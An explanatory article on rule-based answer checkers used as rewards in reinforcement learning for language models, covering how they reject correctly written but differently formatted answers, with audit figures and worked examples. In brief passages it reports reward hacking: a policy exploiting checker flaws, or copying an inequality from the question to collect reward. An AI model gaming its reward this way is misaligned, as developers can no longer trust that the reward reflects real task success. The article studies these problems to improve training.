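# Rigid answer-matching rewards in reinforcement learning for language models: how correct but differently written answers get penalised

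## How a program turns a written answer into a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, the output is given a numerical score called a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A language model's output is text, which is difficult to score. The established method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model, a second neural network that developers train on human judgements about which of two responses is better. For a mathematics problem with one known answer, a simpler method is to use a program that finds the answer in the model's text, compares it with a stored answer, and assigns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

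The shorter method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The policy is the language model being trained, a rollout is one complete response it produces to a question, and the reference answer is the answer stored for that question. A correct answer can be written in many ways. If the reference answer is 1/2 and the policy writes 0.5, some programs give a reward of 1 and others give 0. A reward of 0 has the same effect on training whether the answer was wrong or only written differently.

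### Where the method came from, and why rules

The term comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for training a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. The recipe keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a verification function, which gives a fixed reward for a correct response (10 in the published runs) and nothing otherwise. The developers applied it to school word problems from the GSM8K dataset, harder competition problems from the MATH dataset, and instructions with checkable constraints. They describe it as a simplification of earlier methods in which models learn from their own successful reasoning, and others had already used answer matching to improve mathematical skill alone. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the idea to DeepSeekMath (2024) as well.

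Rule-based rewards became widely used after *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with every reward coming from rules. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward methods, credits that success with making rule-based rewards prominent, and *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) states that most open reasoning models now rely on the approach.

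Gupta and Joshi write that this reward is appealing because it takes little compute, needs no human annotation, and has been widely assumed to be hard to game. DeepSeek gives the last reason in its own papers. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used rules wherever a question allowed them because they resist manipulation, and kept a learned model for free-form answers. For R1-Zero, it dropped learned reward models from reasoning tasks entirely. It had observed that they invite reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the check instead of doing the task. Retraining them would also have taken a lot of compute and complicated the pipeline. The *Tulu 3* team tried adding a reward model's scores to the verified reward and got noisier results than with the verified reward alone.

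All of this is a good argument against rewarding bad responses, but it has little bearing on the failure to reward good ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the strongest form of this argument, claiming that a deterministic check has no reward-model error and so can fail only by passing a solution that isn't genuinely correct. This overlooks correct solutions that the check rejects. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, more cautiously describes the checker as a program that extracts a piece of text, normalises it and compares it under some notion of equivalence, and notes that any of these steps can fail.

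### One response through one checker

Researchers wrote such programs to grade benchmarks before RLVR existed, and later reused them for training, sometimes directly. *Tulu 3* used the matching logic from its MATH evaluation as the training reward. A clear recent example is the procedure that Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) used in *Entropy Regularization* to grade answers to MATH problems. They used it only for grading, but its output could serve as a training reward unchanged.

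Suppose a question asks for the perimeter, in centimetres, of a rectangle with sides x and 3, and the reference answer is `2(x+3)`. The policy writes half a page of working. Along the way it boxes the half-perimeter, `\boxed{x+3}`, and it finishes with `\boxed{2x+6\text{ cm}}`. (This is LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematics. `\boxed{}` draws a frame around its contents, and `\text{}` sets ordinary words.)

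The program first extracts the answer. It takes the last `\boxed{}` in the response and counts opening and closing braces to find where the box ends, since the answer itself contains braces. The result is `2x+6\text{ cm}`. If there had been no box, the program would have looked for an explicit phrase of the form "the final answer is" and read what came after it. It never falls back on the last number in the text. Dhanakshirur and colleagues ruled that out because a digit in the working can happen to match the reference answer, so the program could mark a wrong answer correct.

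Next the program normalises both strings. It deletes units, degree signs, currency signs, text wrappers and the separators in long numbers, and writes fractions and roots in a standard notation. It applies two independent normalisation conventions and accepts a match under either. The response is now `2x+6`, which still differs from `2(x+3)` as a string.

The third step compares numbers. If both strings parse as real numbers, the program accepts them when they agree to within a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. This step would have accepted 0.5 as a match for 1/2, but it does not apply here because x has no value.

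Finally, the program converts both strings to symbolic expressions, subtracts one from the other and simplifies the result. Since 2x + 6 − 2(x + 3) = 0, it accepts the answer, and a reward based on this procedure would be 1. Simplification can run almost indefinitely on some expressions, so each symbolic check has a limit of five seconds. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), a benchmark of university competition problems, sets the same limit. If a check times out, the program has not shown that the two answers are equal, so the response normally gets no reward. Xin counts timeouts and crashes separately from rejections, because a checker that returns no verdict needs a different fix from one that returns the wrong verdict.

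Some checkers used in training runs are stricter than this, and others are more elaborate. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) reads the text between a pair of answer tags and gives a reward of 1 only if it exactly matches the reference answer, so `2x+6` earns nothing. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward that first tries a direct string match and then uses Math-Verify, an open-source comparison library from Hugging Face. *CWM* (2025) runs Math-Verify alongside a custom checker, which generates a set of equivalent forms for each answer and checks whether the sets overlap. The response counts as correct if either program accepts it. The same mathematical answer can therefore earn different rewards under different checkers.

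### How each step can reject a correct answer

Extraction fails when the answer is not where the program looks. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.math*, a ready-made reward for MATH problems, reads only the text between answer tags. A response that states the right number in its last sentence, but outside the tags, earns 0. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the Minerva paper, includes an older, stricter function that searches for the words "Final answer:" and returns nothing if they are missing. The search is case-sensitive, so "Final Answer:" with a capital A fails.

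Looser extraction can also pick out the wrong number. For GSM8K, *Tulu 3* takes the final number in the response. A rollout that ends "so she has 12 apples left after 3 days" would be graded on the 3 instead of the 12.

A checker that only compares strings, or does little more, will fail to match 1/2 with 0.5. The training reward in *Guided-RLVR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two strings, ignoring case, and then tries to convert both to decimal numbers. The prompt also tells the policy to write every fraction in LaTeX. Plain decimal conversion cannot read `\frac{1}{2}`, so if the stored answer is 0.5, a rollout that followed the prompt would get no credit. The PyTorch code calls Math-Verify if it is installed. If the package is missing or raises an error, the code deletes spaces, commas, dollar signs and a few layout commands and compares the remaining strings, so `\frac{1}{2}`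 and 0.5 do not match. Xin also shows pairs in which a checker accepts an expression but rejects the same expression followed by a full stop.

Normalisation fails when equivalent answers use different units, and later steps cannot correct this. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes". If the program deletes the units, it is left with two different numbers, 3 and 180, and if it keeps them, it has two different strings. The paper's other example, 0.5π and 90° as the size of an angle, fails for the same reason, because without its degree sign the second answer is just 90. To accept either pair, the program would need a rule for converting units that someone had thought to write.

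Even a numeric comparison can reject a correct answer. The code printed in the Minerva paper treats two numbers as equal if their difference is smaller than one hundredth of their mean. If the reference answer and the response are both −2, the difference is 0 and one hundredth of the mean is −0.02. Because 0 is not smaller than −0.02, the function returns "not equal". As printed, it rejects every exactly matching answer that is negative or zero.

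Tolerances can also be too loose. A relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴ allows a gap of 0.01 around a reference answer of 100 but a gap of 1 around 10,000. Xin points out that a checker with this setting therefore accepts 10,001 when the reference answer is 10,000.

A program can compare two answers symbolically only after parsing both. In *Putnam-AXIOM*, if either answer fails to parse, the program treats them as not equivalent, which the paper describes as a deliberate policy of accepting only mathematics. A boxed "three" is therefore marked wrong when the reference answer is 3. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* calls it crucial to wrap the stored reference answer in `\boxed{}` before parsing, because parsing it without the wrapper can change the expression.

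Some rejections are intentional. Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* documentation explains that the library returns false if the reference answer is the interval (1, 2) and the response is the inequality 1 < x < 2, but true if the reference is the inequality and the response is the interval. The developers reasoned that a policy asked to solve an inequality could otherwise collect the reward by copying the inequality from the question, and they provide a setting that allows the comparison in both directions. The precaution is sensible, but it also denies the reward to a rollout that solved the problem and wrote the solution as an inequality. The same documentation recommends stricter parsing for rewards than for ordinary use, so that the policy has to produce fully valid LaTeX, which means the developers are also using the correctness check to enforce a way of writing.

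### Paying for format

Many training runs enforce the way of writing explicitly by adding a format reward, which goes to any response in the required form, whether or not the answer is right. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate that model, the accuracy and format rewards are each typically 1 for success and 0 or −1 for failure. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the required form was a pair of tags around the reasoning, and the final reward was the sum of the accuracy and format rewards, weighted equally. If each is worth 1, a wrong answer with the tags gets the same reward as a correct answer without them.

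Later implementations usually give format a smaller share. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.environments.rewards*, the documentation of a training library, describes a reward for geometry problems that is calculated by default as 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format, so a correct boxed answer without the required tags still earns 0.9. The PyTorch code instead checks an answer only if it is inside the answer tags. A correct answer there earns 1.0 and a wrong one earns 0.1. A response with no answer in the tags earns 0, even if it gives the correct answer elsewhere.

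Neither scheme helps a correct answer that is in the right place but in a notation the checker rejects. Such an answer earns 0.1 for its format, the same as a wrong answer in the same place.

A separate format reward is not necessary. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* rewarded only correctness, and with a suitable prompt the base model learned the required format early in training. A correctness reward based only on the text between two tags already rewards the model for using them.

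### Names for the errors, and what the group does with them

A checker's verdict and the truth can combine in four ways.

| | The checker accepts (reward 1) | The checker rejects (reward 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is correct** | True positive: 1/2 for 1/2 | False negative: 0.5 for 1/2, under string matching |
| **The answer is wrong** | False positive: 10,001 for 10,000, under a loose tolerance | True negative: 1/3 for 1/2 |

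A single rule can make a program reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. If the program deletes units before comparing answers, and the reference answer is "3 hours", it rejects "180 minutes" and accepts "3 minutes".

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share it rejects. The false-negative rate is easy to confuse with the correct share of rejections, which is the share of rejected answers that are correct. If 60 of 100 rollouts are correct and a checker accepts 48 of those and no others, its precision is 100%, its recall is 80% and its false-negative rate is 20%. It rejects 52 answers, 12 of them correct, so the correct share of rejections is 23%. If the same checker grades a weaker policy that gets only 10 of 100 right, and accepts 8 of those 10, its recall is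 still 80%. But it now rejects 92 answers, only 2 of them correct, so the correct share of rejections drops to about 2%.

All of these measures depend on what counts as correct. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designer wants valid reasoning as well as the right result, a right result from a faulty argument is a false positive. The form of the answer can also matter. If the reference answer is 1/3, then 12/36 is correct for most purposes, but rejecting it is fair if the question asked for a fraction in lowest terms.

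How a verdict changes the policy depends on the training algorithm. *Tulu 3* used an older one, proximal policy optimisation. *DeepSeek-R1* used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the policy answers each question several times, 16 in DeepSeek's runs, and the checker scores every rollout in this group. The algorithm then makes rollouts that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. A rollout's advantage is its distance from that average, scaled by how much the group's rewards vary. If all 16 rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the rewards do not change the policy.

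Suppose 10 of the 16 rollouts are correct, but 2 of those 10 give the answer as a decimal and the checker accepts only the fraction. Eight rollouts then get a reward of 1 and eight get 0, so the average is one half. The two decimal answers score below average, as do the six wrong ones, and the update makes all eight less likely.

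## Tests of checking programs on rewritten reference answers

Counting a checker's false negatives requires knowing which of the rejected answers are correct. Having people read them takes labour, and having another model judge them adds that model's mistakes. In an audit published in September 2026, Xin avoided both problems by rewriting the reference answer in a way that cannot change its meaning, then asking the checker whether the two versions match. For example, `\frac{1}{2}` becomes `\dfrac{1}{2}`, which prints the same fraction in larger type. The rewrite must be correct, so any rejection is a proven false negative.

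The method can also detect false positives. Adding 1 to a numerical answer always makes it wrong, so a checker that accepts the changed answer has made an error. Software engineers call this method metamorphic testing. They normally use it on models, changing the input in a way that should not change the output, but Xin used it on the checker.

The audit covers 4,990 reference answers, of which 2,990 come from the mathematics datasets GSM8K, MATH and Big-Math. Xin made up the other 2,000 in the style of MATH answers, because only 0.1% of the answers in the datasets use set or interval notation. Xin applied 43 transformations to these answers and ran four checkers on the results, which gave 76,855 verdicts per checker and 307,420 in total. Of each checker's 76,855 pairs, 31,266 test whether it recognises the same mathematics in a different notation. The rest either change the meaning or add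 something that a checker may not be designed to read, such as a box or a unit. No model wrote any of the answers and Xin trained no models, so the audit measures only the checkers.

### Acceptance rates for four checkers

Two of the four checkers are configurations of Math-Verify, one looking for LaTeX and the other for plain expressions such as 1/2. The third is the string normaliser from DeepSeekMath, which cleans up both answers and compares the text. Xin built the fourth as a reference version of a common design. It tries an exact string match, then a numerical comparison, then a symbolic comparison with the SymPy algebra library.

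| Checker | Pairs scored | Accepted | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 0% |
| Symbolic checker | 31,266 | 87.3% | 12.7% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 31,266 | 79.9% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 22,953 | 53.8% | 0% |

All of these answers were correct, so a perfect checker would accept 100%. According to the best-known earlier figure, which Xin takes from a Hugging Face guide, a standard grading program accepts about 94% of its own reference answers. The audit shows that the acceptance rate depends heavily on the program.

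Xin describes the 41-point spread as a result on identical inputs, but the checkers were scored on different numbers of pairs. Xin judged which kinds of rewrite each checker is meant to handle, scored it only on those, and published the assignments so that others can dispute them. The string normaliser rejected every unreduced fraction and every rewritten set, but under these assignments neither counts against it. If all 31,266 pairs counted, its acceptance rate would fall to about 87%, level with the symbolic checker, and the plain-expression setting would fall to about 42%.

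Excluding the synthetic answers also changes the rates, to 87.8% for the string normaliser, 88.3% for the symbolic checker, 84.1% for the LaTeX setting and 57.5% for the plain-expression setting. The top two change places, although Xin writes that the ordering is preserved. The spread shrinks to 31 points, but the large gap between the two Math-Verify settings remains.

Those two settings gave opposite verdicts on 49.9% of the 31,266 pairs, but 8,313 of the pairs use forms that the plain-expression setting is not meant to read. Xin's rejection rates for each category imply that nearly half of the disagreements are among those pairs. On the remaining 22,953, the settings disagree about 36% of the time. That is still a lot of disagreement within one library, and it supports Xin's recommendation that anyone reporting an accuracy figure should also report the checker, its version and its settings.

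### Full stops and line breaks

Some of the rejected rewrites are almost indistinguishable from the original. These pairs come from Xin's examples:

| Reference answer | Rewrite | LaTeX setting | Plain-expression setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| `\frac{1}{2}` | `\frac{1}{2}.` | Rejects | Rejects |
| `\frac{1}{2}` | The same, followed by a line break | Rejects | Rejects |
| `\frac{1}{2}` | `\dfrac{1}{2}` | Accepts | Rejects |
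| `(a+5)(b+2)` | `\left(a+5\right)\left(b+2\right)` | Accepts | Rejects |

The commands `\left` and `\right` only adjust the height of the brackets.

Whitespace and punctuation account for 93.0% of the failures under the LaTeX setting and 74.1% under the plain-expression setting. Xin concludes that the main problem is untidy strings, which are easy to clean, rather than the difficulty of parsing mathematics. The reward code that Ant Group (2025) published with its training system AReaL does this in two lines, by deleting line breaks and final full stops before comparing answers.

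But these percentages depend on how many rewrites of each kind Xin made. Whitespace and punctuation changes make up 15,704 of the 31,266 pairs, because a full stop can follow any answer but only a fraction can be left unreduced. The LaTeX setting rejected 37.2% of these pairs and 37.5% of the rewritten sets, but there were only 634 rewritten sets, so they account for 3.8% of its failures. If the two categories had been the same size, they would have contributed about equally.

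Outside the audit, the policy determines how often each form appears, and Xin acknowledges that models do not produce the rewrites at equal rates. A policy that never puts a full stop inside its answer would avoid most of the LaTeX setting's failures, and its false-negative rate could be well below the audit's. The measured error is therefore not necessarily a lower bound on the false-negative rate for real outputs, although Xin calls it one.

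### What Math-Verify expects as input

Hugging Face's documentation for Math-Verify recommends the plain-expression setting for reference answers that are simple numbers and the LaTeX setting for reference answers in LaTeX. This considerably weakens the case against the plain-expression setting, which rejected 46% of pairs. Xin decided which pairs were in scope by the kind of rewrite, not the kind of answer, and so counted `\frac{1}{2}` followed by a full stop as a fair test of a setting designed for 1/2. Some of the rejections are therefore due to a user choosing the wrong setting.

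Hugging Face recommends using both settings together for responses unless the user controls how the model writes. Xin calls the LaTeX setting the library's default, but according to the documentation, the default also uses both. The audit tested each setting only by itself, so it gives no acceptance rate for the configuration that most users would get.

The documentation also says that LaTeX must be inside delimiters, such as dollar signs or `\boxed{}`. Without them, the LaTeX setting extracts nothing from `x = 1`. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier*, a wrapper around the library, has an option to add delimiters to bare answers. Xin must have supplied them, since the LaTeX setting accepted all 2,062 unreduced fractions, but the paper does not explain how. The method could matter for the line breaks, because single dollar signs work only within one line. If Xin put them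 around an answer that already ended in a line break, the library would have found no expression to read.

The position of the full stop matters in a similar way. A model that ends a sentence with a boxed answer normally puts the full stop after the closing brace, so a program that reads only the contents of the box skips it. Xin's rewrite instead attaches the full stop to the expression itself.

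Xin also put answers inside `\boxed{}`, which is one of the documented delimiters, but the LaTeX setting still accepted only 75.1% of them. (The plain-expression setting accepted 8.0% and the string normaliser none, though Xin does not count these rejections as errors.) The LaTeX setting may have rejected the other quarter because of how the reference answer was formatted. NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a guide to writing checkers, puts the reference answer in a box too before passing it to Math-Verify.

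Math-Verify did much better in a smaller test. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generated awkward responses to simple arithmetic questions and ran the library on 100 of them. It accepted all 40 correct ones. Forty easy cases cannot rule out a false-negative rate of several per cent, but a rate like the 20% in Xin's audit would almost certainly have shown up. The results most likely differ because Ray tested complete responses, while Xin tested isolated answer strings.

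### Crashes counted apart from rejections

Xin ran each comparison in a separate process with a five-second limit. The audit counts crashes and timeouts separately from rejections, so it also reports each checker's coverage, the share of inputs on which it returns any verdict.

Without this distinction, a broken checker can look very strict. Ray gave jsonschema, a program that checks the structure of data, 80 faulty commands of the kind that models send to software tools. It accepted none of them, which would be a perfect score, but it had been unable to parse any of them and would not have accepted correct versions either.

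Xin's symbolic checker accepted 87.3% of the rewrites and rejected none. The other 12.7% caused parsing errors, including all 2,062 unreduced fractions and all 634 rewritten sets. A better equality test would not recover any of these, because the program failed before comparing them. Some of the errors may be specific to Xin's installation, which used one fixed version of ANTLR4, the software that runs the parser. Xin notes that other versions behave differently.

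Xin also reports that this checker was right about every rewrite it judged, but the pairs that got through the parser were easy. The string normaliser, which cleans up the text and compares it without any algebra, disagreed with the checker on only 0.4% of them, so it was also right about the other 99.6%.

Math-Verify returned a verdict on every input, but it may still have failed on some. According to Hugging Face's *Releases*, since version 0.8.0 the library has passed its internal errors to the calling program only on request. Xin tested version 0.9.0 and does not mention whether that option was on. If it was off, some of the recorded rejections could be hidden errors. CAMEL-AI's wrapper distinguishes errors from rejections by first checking whether the library parsed both answers, and it reports an error if not.

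During training, the policy is usually penalised as much for a crash in the checking program as for a rejected answer, as in Ant Group's code, even though the crash may be unrelated to how the answer is written. For example, Math-Verify's timeout works only in a program's main thread, so a proposed change to verl, another training library, runs Math-Verify in separate processes. Developers can also leave out the failed cases. The accuracy reward in Hugging Face's *Reward Functions* skips an example if it cannot parse the reference answer, so the policy is not penalised for a fault in the dataset.

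### A tolerance that grows with the answer

The symbolic checker's other defect is the loose relative tolerance, 1 part in 10,000, that lets 10,001 pass for 10,000. In the usual form of this test, the program accepts a response *a* for a reference answer *r* when

|a − r| ≤ 0.0001 × max(|a|, |r|).

If the reference answer is 1,000 and the response is 1,001, the program rejects the response because the gap of 1 exceeds the permitted 0.1001. If the reference answer is 10,000 and the response is 10,001, the permitted gap is 1.0001, so the program accepts the response.

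Xin's results show this threshold. The checker rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers where the reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 where it was 10,000 or more. Its average false-positive rate of 16.0% therefore combines a rate of 0% below the threshold with 100% at or above it. The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer.

Xin built this checker for the audit, not for training, but Ant Group's reward code has the same tolerance. If the answer to a counting question is 12,376, a policy trained with that code would get full reward for 12,375 or 12,377. To allow for percentages, the code also accepts answers 100 times too large or too small, so if the correct answer is 50, it accepts both 0.5 and 5,000.

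Tightening the tolerance creates false negatives. NVIDIA advises choosing it to suit the task, and its guide's example uses 1 part in a million. At that setting, 10,001 is no longer accepted as 10,000, though 1,000,001 is still accepted as 1,000,000. A response of 0.33333 for one third, which the looser setting accepts, is now rejected. Whole numbers and rounded decimals need different rules, and Ant Group's file contains disabled code that provides them. For a whole-number reference answer, the code would round the response to the nearest whole number and require an almost exact match. For a decimal, it would round the response to as many places as the reference answer has.

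## How often checkers reject correct answers that models write

Xin's audit shows that checkers make mistakes, but it doesn't measure how often they do so on answers that models write. To measure this, researchers collect real responses, run a checker on them and work out which of the rejected ones were correct. Two teams did this on a large scale in 2025, both relying on language models to judge correctness. Their best-known figures, 14% and 38.5%, measure different things.

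### Recall on mathematics and science questions

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, drew 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets that developers use for reinforcement learning. Four models, two that write short solutions and two from DeepSeek that reason at length, answered them, giving 8,000 responses. OpenAI's GPT-4o then received each question with the reference answer and the model's answer, and labelled the two answers as equivalent or not.

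The team tested three rule-based checkers on responses from one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The checker from the verl training library mostly compares strings. The other two, Math-Verify and the one Qwen's developers wrote for their own evaluations, can also interpret LaTeX. The table gives each checker's recall.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Mean of the four | General science |
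|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% | 47% |

The checkers very rarely accepted wrong answers. Their precision on the mathematics datasets was almost always above 99%, and the lowest was 98.8%, for Math-Verify on Skywork-OR1.

Huang and colleagues report an average recall of 86% in their introduction and conclude that checkers reject 14% of correct responses. The 86% matches the mean for verl's checker, the simplest of the three. The mean over all three checkers and all four datasets is 90.5%, so on average they reject about 9.5% of correct responses. The introduction also gives a recall of 84% for Skywork-OR1, which matches the mean of the three checkers on that dataset.

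The four mathematics datasets are a favourable test for the checkers because their answers are short and the people who assembled the datasets mostly chose questions whose answers rules can check. The last column of the table shows results for WebInstruct-Verified, which includes physics and finance. On that dataset, the best checker rejected 42% of correct answers and the worst rejected 65%.

False-negative rates also vary between studies that test checkers on similar questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a rate of 10.4% for a rule-based checker on MATH-500, a set of 500 questions from MATH. That is about twice the rate that Huang and colleagues found for Math-Verify on MATH.

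### A second look at 226,000 rejections

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined responses that a rule-based checker had rejected. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answer each of the more than 250,000 mathematics problems in Big-Math-RL-Verified four times, then checked the responses with Prime Verifier, which recognises some equivalent LaTeX as well as identical strings. They kept every response that had a boxed answer but failed the check, about 226,000 responses to 95,000 problems.

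Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini, judged these responses again, and the team counted a response as a false negative only if both models called it correct. Both did so for 87,000 responses, or 38.5%. The checker had rejected at least one correct response for 40,000 of the 95,000 problems. The rate was highest for problems from CN_K12, a set of Chinese school questions, where it exceeded half. Xu and colleagues read 200 of the 87,000 responses themselves and found one that the models had called correct although part of the solution was missing.

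### Why 14% and 38.5% are compatible

The 14% is the share of correct answers that were rejected (the false-negative rate), while the 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were correct.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 responses and 800 are correct. A checker with 86% recall and no false positives accepts 688 of the correct responses and rejects the other 112. It also rejects all 200 wrong ones. Of the 312 responses it rejects, 112 (36%) are correct. A checker that rejects 14% of correct answers can therefore produce a figure close to the one in *TinyV*.

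The abstract of *TinyV* confuses the two when it states that false negatives affect "over 38% of model-generated responses". Four responses to each of 250,000 problems make a million responses, and 87,000 is less than 9% of that total.

The same counts give a rough false-negative rate. If the checker rejected 226,000 of a million responses, it accepted at most 774,000. If all 774,000 were correct, the model wrote 861,000 correct responses, and the checker rejected 87,000 of them, or about 10%. The rate would be higher if some accepted responses were wrong, or if many responses had no box and were left out of the count. This estimate is close to the 9.5% average from the other audit.

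Huang and colleagues scored a random guesser on the answers that Math-Verify had rejected. Because the guesser accepts answers at random, its precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) equals, on average, the share of rejected answers that were correct. Its precision was 24% on MATH, 7% on DeepScaleR and 18% on each of the other two datasets. These estimates are noisy, but they suggest that well under 38.5% of the rejected answers were correct for that model and checker.

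The share of rejected answers that are correct also depends on the model's accuracy, so the same checker looks worse with a better model. If the model in the example got 950 answers right instead of 800, the checker would reject 133 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, so 73% of the rejected answers would be correct.

### What the rejected answers look like

Xu and colleagues sorted the causes of false negatives into seven classes with 31 subclasses, and had Grok-3-mini assign these to the affected problems. The most common cause was language, followed by formatting and then notation. The table lists these three first, and the other rows are in no particular order.

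| Cause | Reference answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Any odd number of participants | odd |
| Formatting | 18.8° | 18.8 |
| Notation | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Equivalent expressions | 2^(−2/3) | 1/∛4 |
| Form of a number | 10³ | 1000 |
| Sets and lists | (1,2,3) | (1;2;3) |
| Choice of symbols | … + πk | … + nπ |

"Language" here means that either answer contains ordinary words. These cases are harder to fix than the others because a rule that equates "odd" with "any odd number of participants" works for only one question, whereas deleting degree signs works for every angle.

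The top two classes are hard to separate. In the taxonomy, `n` for `N=n` is a formatting difference, but `w=16, d=3, a=1, b=1` for `16,3,1,1` is a language difference. If the judge had classified such cases differently, formatting might have ranked first.

Detecting some wrongful rejections requires mathematical knowledge. One question in Huang and colleagues' audit asks how many times the diagonals of an n-sided polygon intersect inside it, if no three diagonals meet at one point. The reference answer is C_n^4, a notation for the number of ways to choose 4 items from n. The model wrote n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, which is the same number. To accept this answer, a program has to interpret C_n^4 as a count of combinations, not as a variable raised to the fourth power.

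Other examples in *TinyV* are correct only under a generous reading, such as 1.3% for 1.27%, 85.71 for 600/7, and x¹, x² for x₁, x₂. Whether to accept the first two depends on the precision the question required. In the third, the raised numbers would normally be read as powers, which changes the meaning.

A particular formatting fault can also affect few answers. In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) trained image-reading models on geometry problems and found that their checker did not remove a typeset degree mark, so it marked 62° as wrong when the reference answer was 62. When they fixed the bug and rescored 57,600 stored responses, 237 verdicts changed, all from incorrect to correct.

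The bug affected 0.4% of all responses. Cakiroglu and colleagues' five main models answered about 36% of test questions correctly, so if that rate held across all responses, the bug affected roughly 1% of correct answers. The count covers only this bug, so the checker's total false-negative rate could be higher. It may also understate how often a model trained without this checker would trigger the bug, because the five models had been trained with the faulty checker, which discouraged them from writing degree marks.

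### Harder questions or stronger models

Huang and colleagues report that false negatives become more common as models get stronger. With Math-Verify, recall averaged about 92% for the two DeepSeek models and was considerably higher for the two weaker models. If the pattern is general, a checker will do worse as the policy improves. But they attribute the pattern to the questions, because strong models solve complex problems that weak models get wrong, and checkers do worse on the answers to those problems.

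A checker can have a higher false-negative rate on a strong model than on a weak one even if both write their answers in the same way, because a larger share of the strong model's correct answers can be to hard questions. Suppose a checker rejects 5% of correct answers to easy questions and 20% of correct answers to hard ones. If a weak model solves 80 of 100 easy questions and 20 of 100 hard ones, the checker rejects 8 of its 100 correct answers, or 8%. If a strong model solves all 200 questions, the checker rejects 25 of its answers, or 12.5%.

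To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare models with similar training on questions that all of them solved. The two DeepSeek models differ from the other two both in strength and in how they learned to reason, and may have picked up different writing habits.

The questions have a much clearer effect. With the same model and the same checker, Math-Verify, recall fell from 95% on MATH to 47% on general science. Difficulty alone explains less than Huang and colleagues suggest when they conclude that harder datasets have lower recall. For the two checkers that interpret LaTeX, recall was clearly lower only on Skywork-OR1 and nearly the same on the other three datasets.

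Rejections also cluster on particular questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that sampled eight responses per question and measured an intraclass correlation of 0.53 for checker failures, so about half of the variation in failures was between questions rather than between responses to the same question. They add that differences in difficulty may explain part of the clustering.

Checkers are probably more likely to reject correct answers that are long and structured, although the evidence doesn't give a rate. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) studied questions whose answers are equations, sets, matrices and similar objects. They collected 168 cases where Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed about whether two answers were equivalent. Human labels agreed with o3 in 94% of them. The sample contains only disagreements, so it shows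 which judge was usually right but not how often the two disagree.

There is little evidence from training itself. Xu and colleagues followed two models through training and found that the cumulative share of questions with at least one false negative rose to 46.7% for one and 50.5% for the other. They suggest that the models were trying out more answer formats, but a cumulative share can only go up, so the rise doesn't show that the rate of false negatives increased.

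Gupta and Joshi hypothesise that answer-matching checkers get worse as the policy improves. The main evidence is that a checker with no reference answer rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest quarter. But that checker has to judge each solution unaided, so hard problems are difficult for it in a way that they aren't for a program comparing two strings.

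### How far to trust the labels

Huang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with those of two people on 1,000 responses, 200 from each mathematics dataset and 200 from the science dataset. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93. This measure corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when two judges always agree.

But most of these responses are probably easy to judge, and the measured false-negative rate depends on the difficult ones. On Skywork-OR1, GPT-4o had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.97 against the human labels. If it wrongly accepted about as many answers as it wrongly rejected, about 3% of the answers it marked correct were wrong. A rule-based checker would reject nearly all of those, and each rejection would count as a false negative in the audit. The measured rates on that dataset are 12% to 22%, so labelling errors could explain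 a few percentage points but not most of the measured rate.

Xu and colleagues reduced this risk by counting a rejection as a mistake only when two models agreed that the answer was correct. Their manual check suggests that very few of the 87,000 answers counted this way were actually wrong. They did not manually check the other 139,000 rejections, where one or both models may have missed a correct answer, so the 38.5% figure could be too low.

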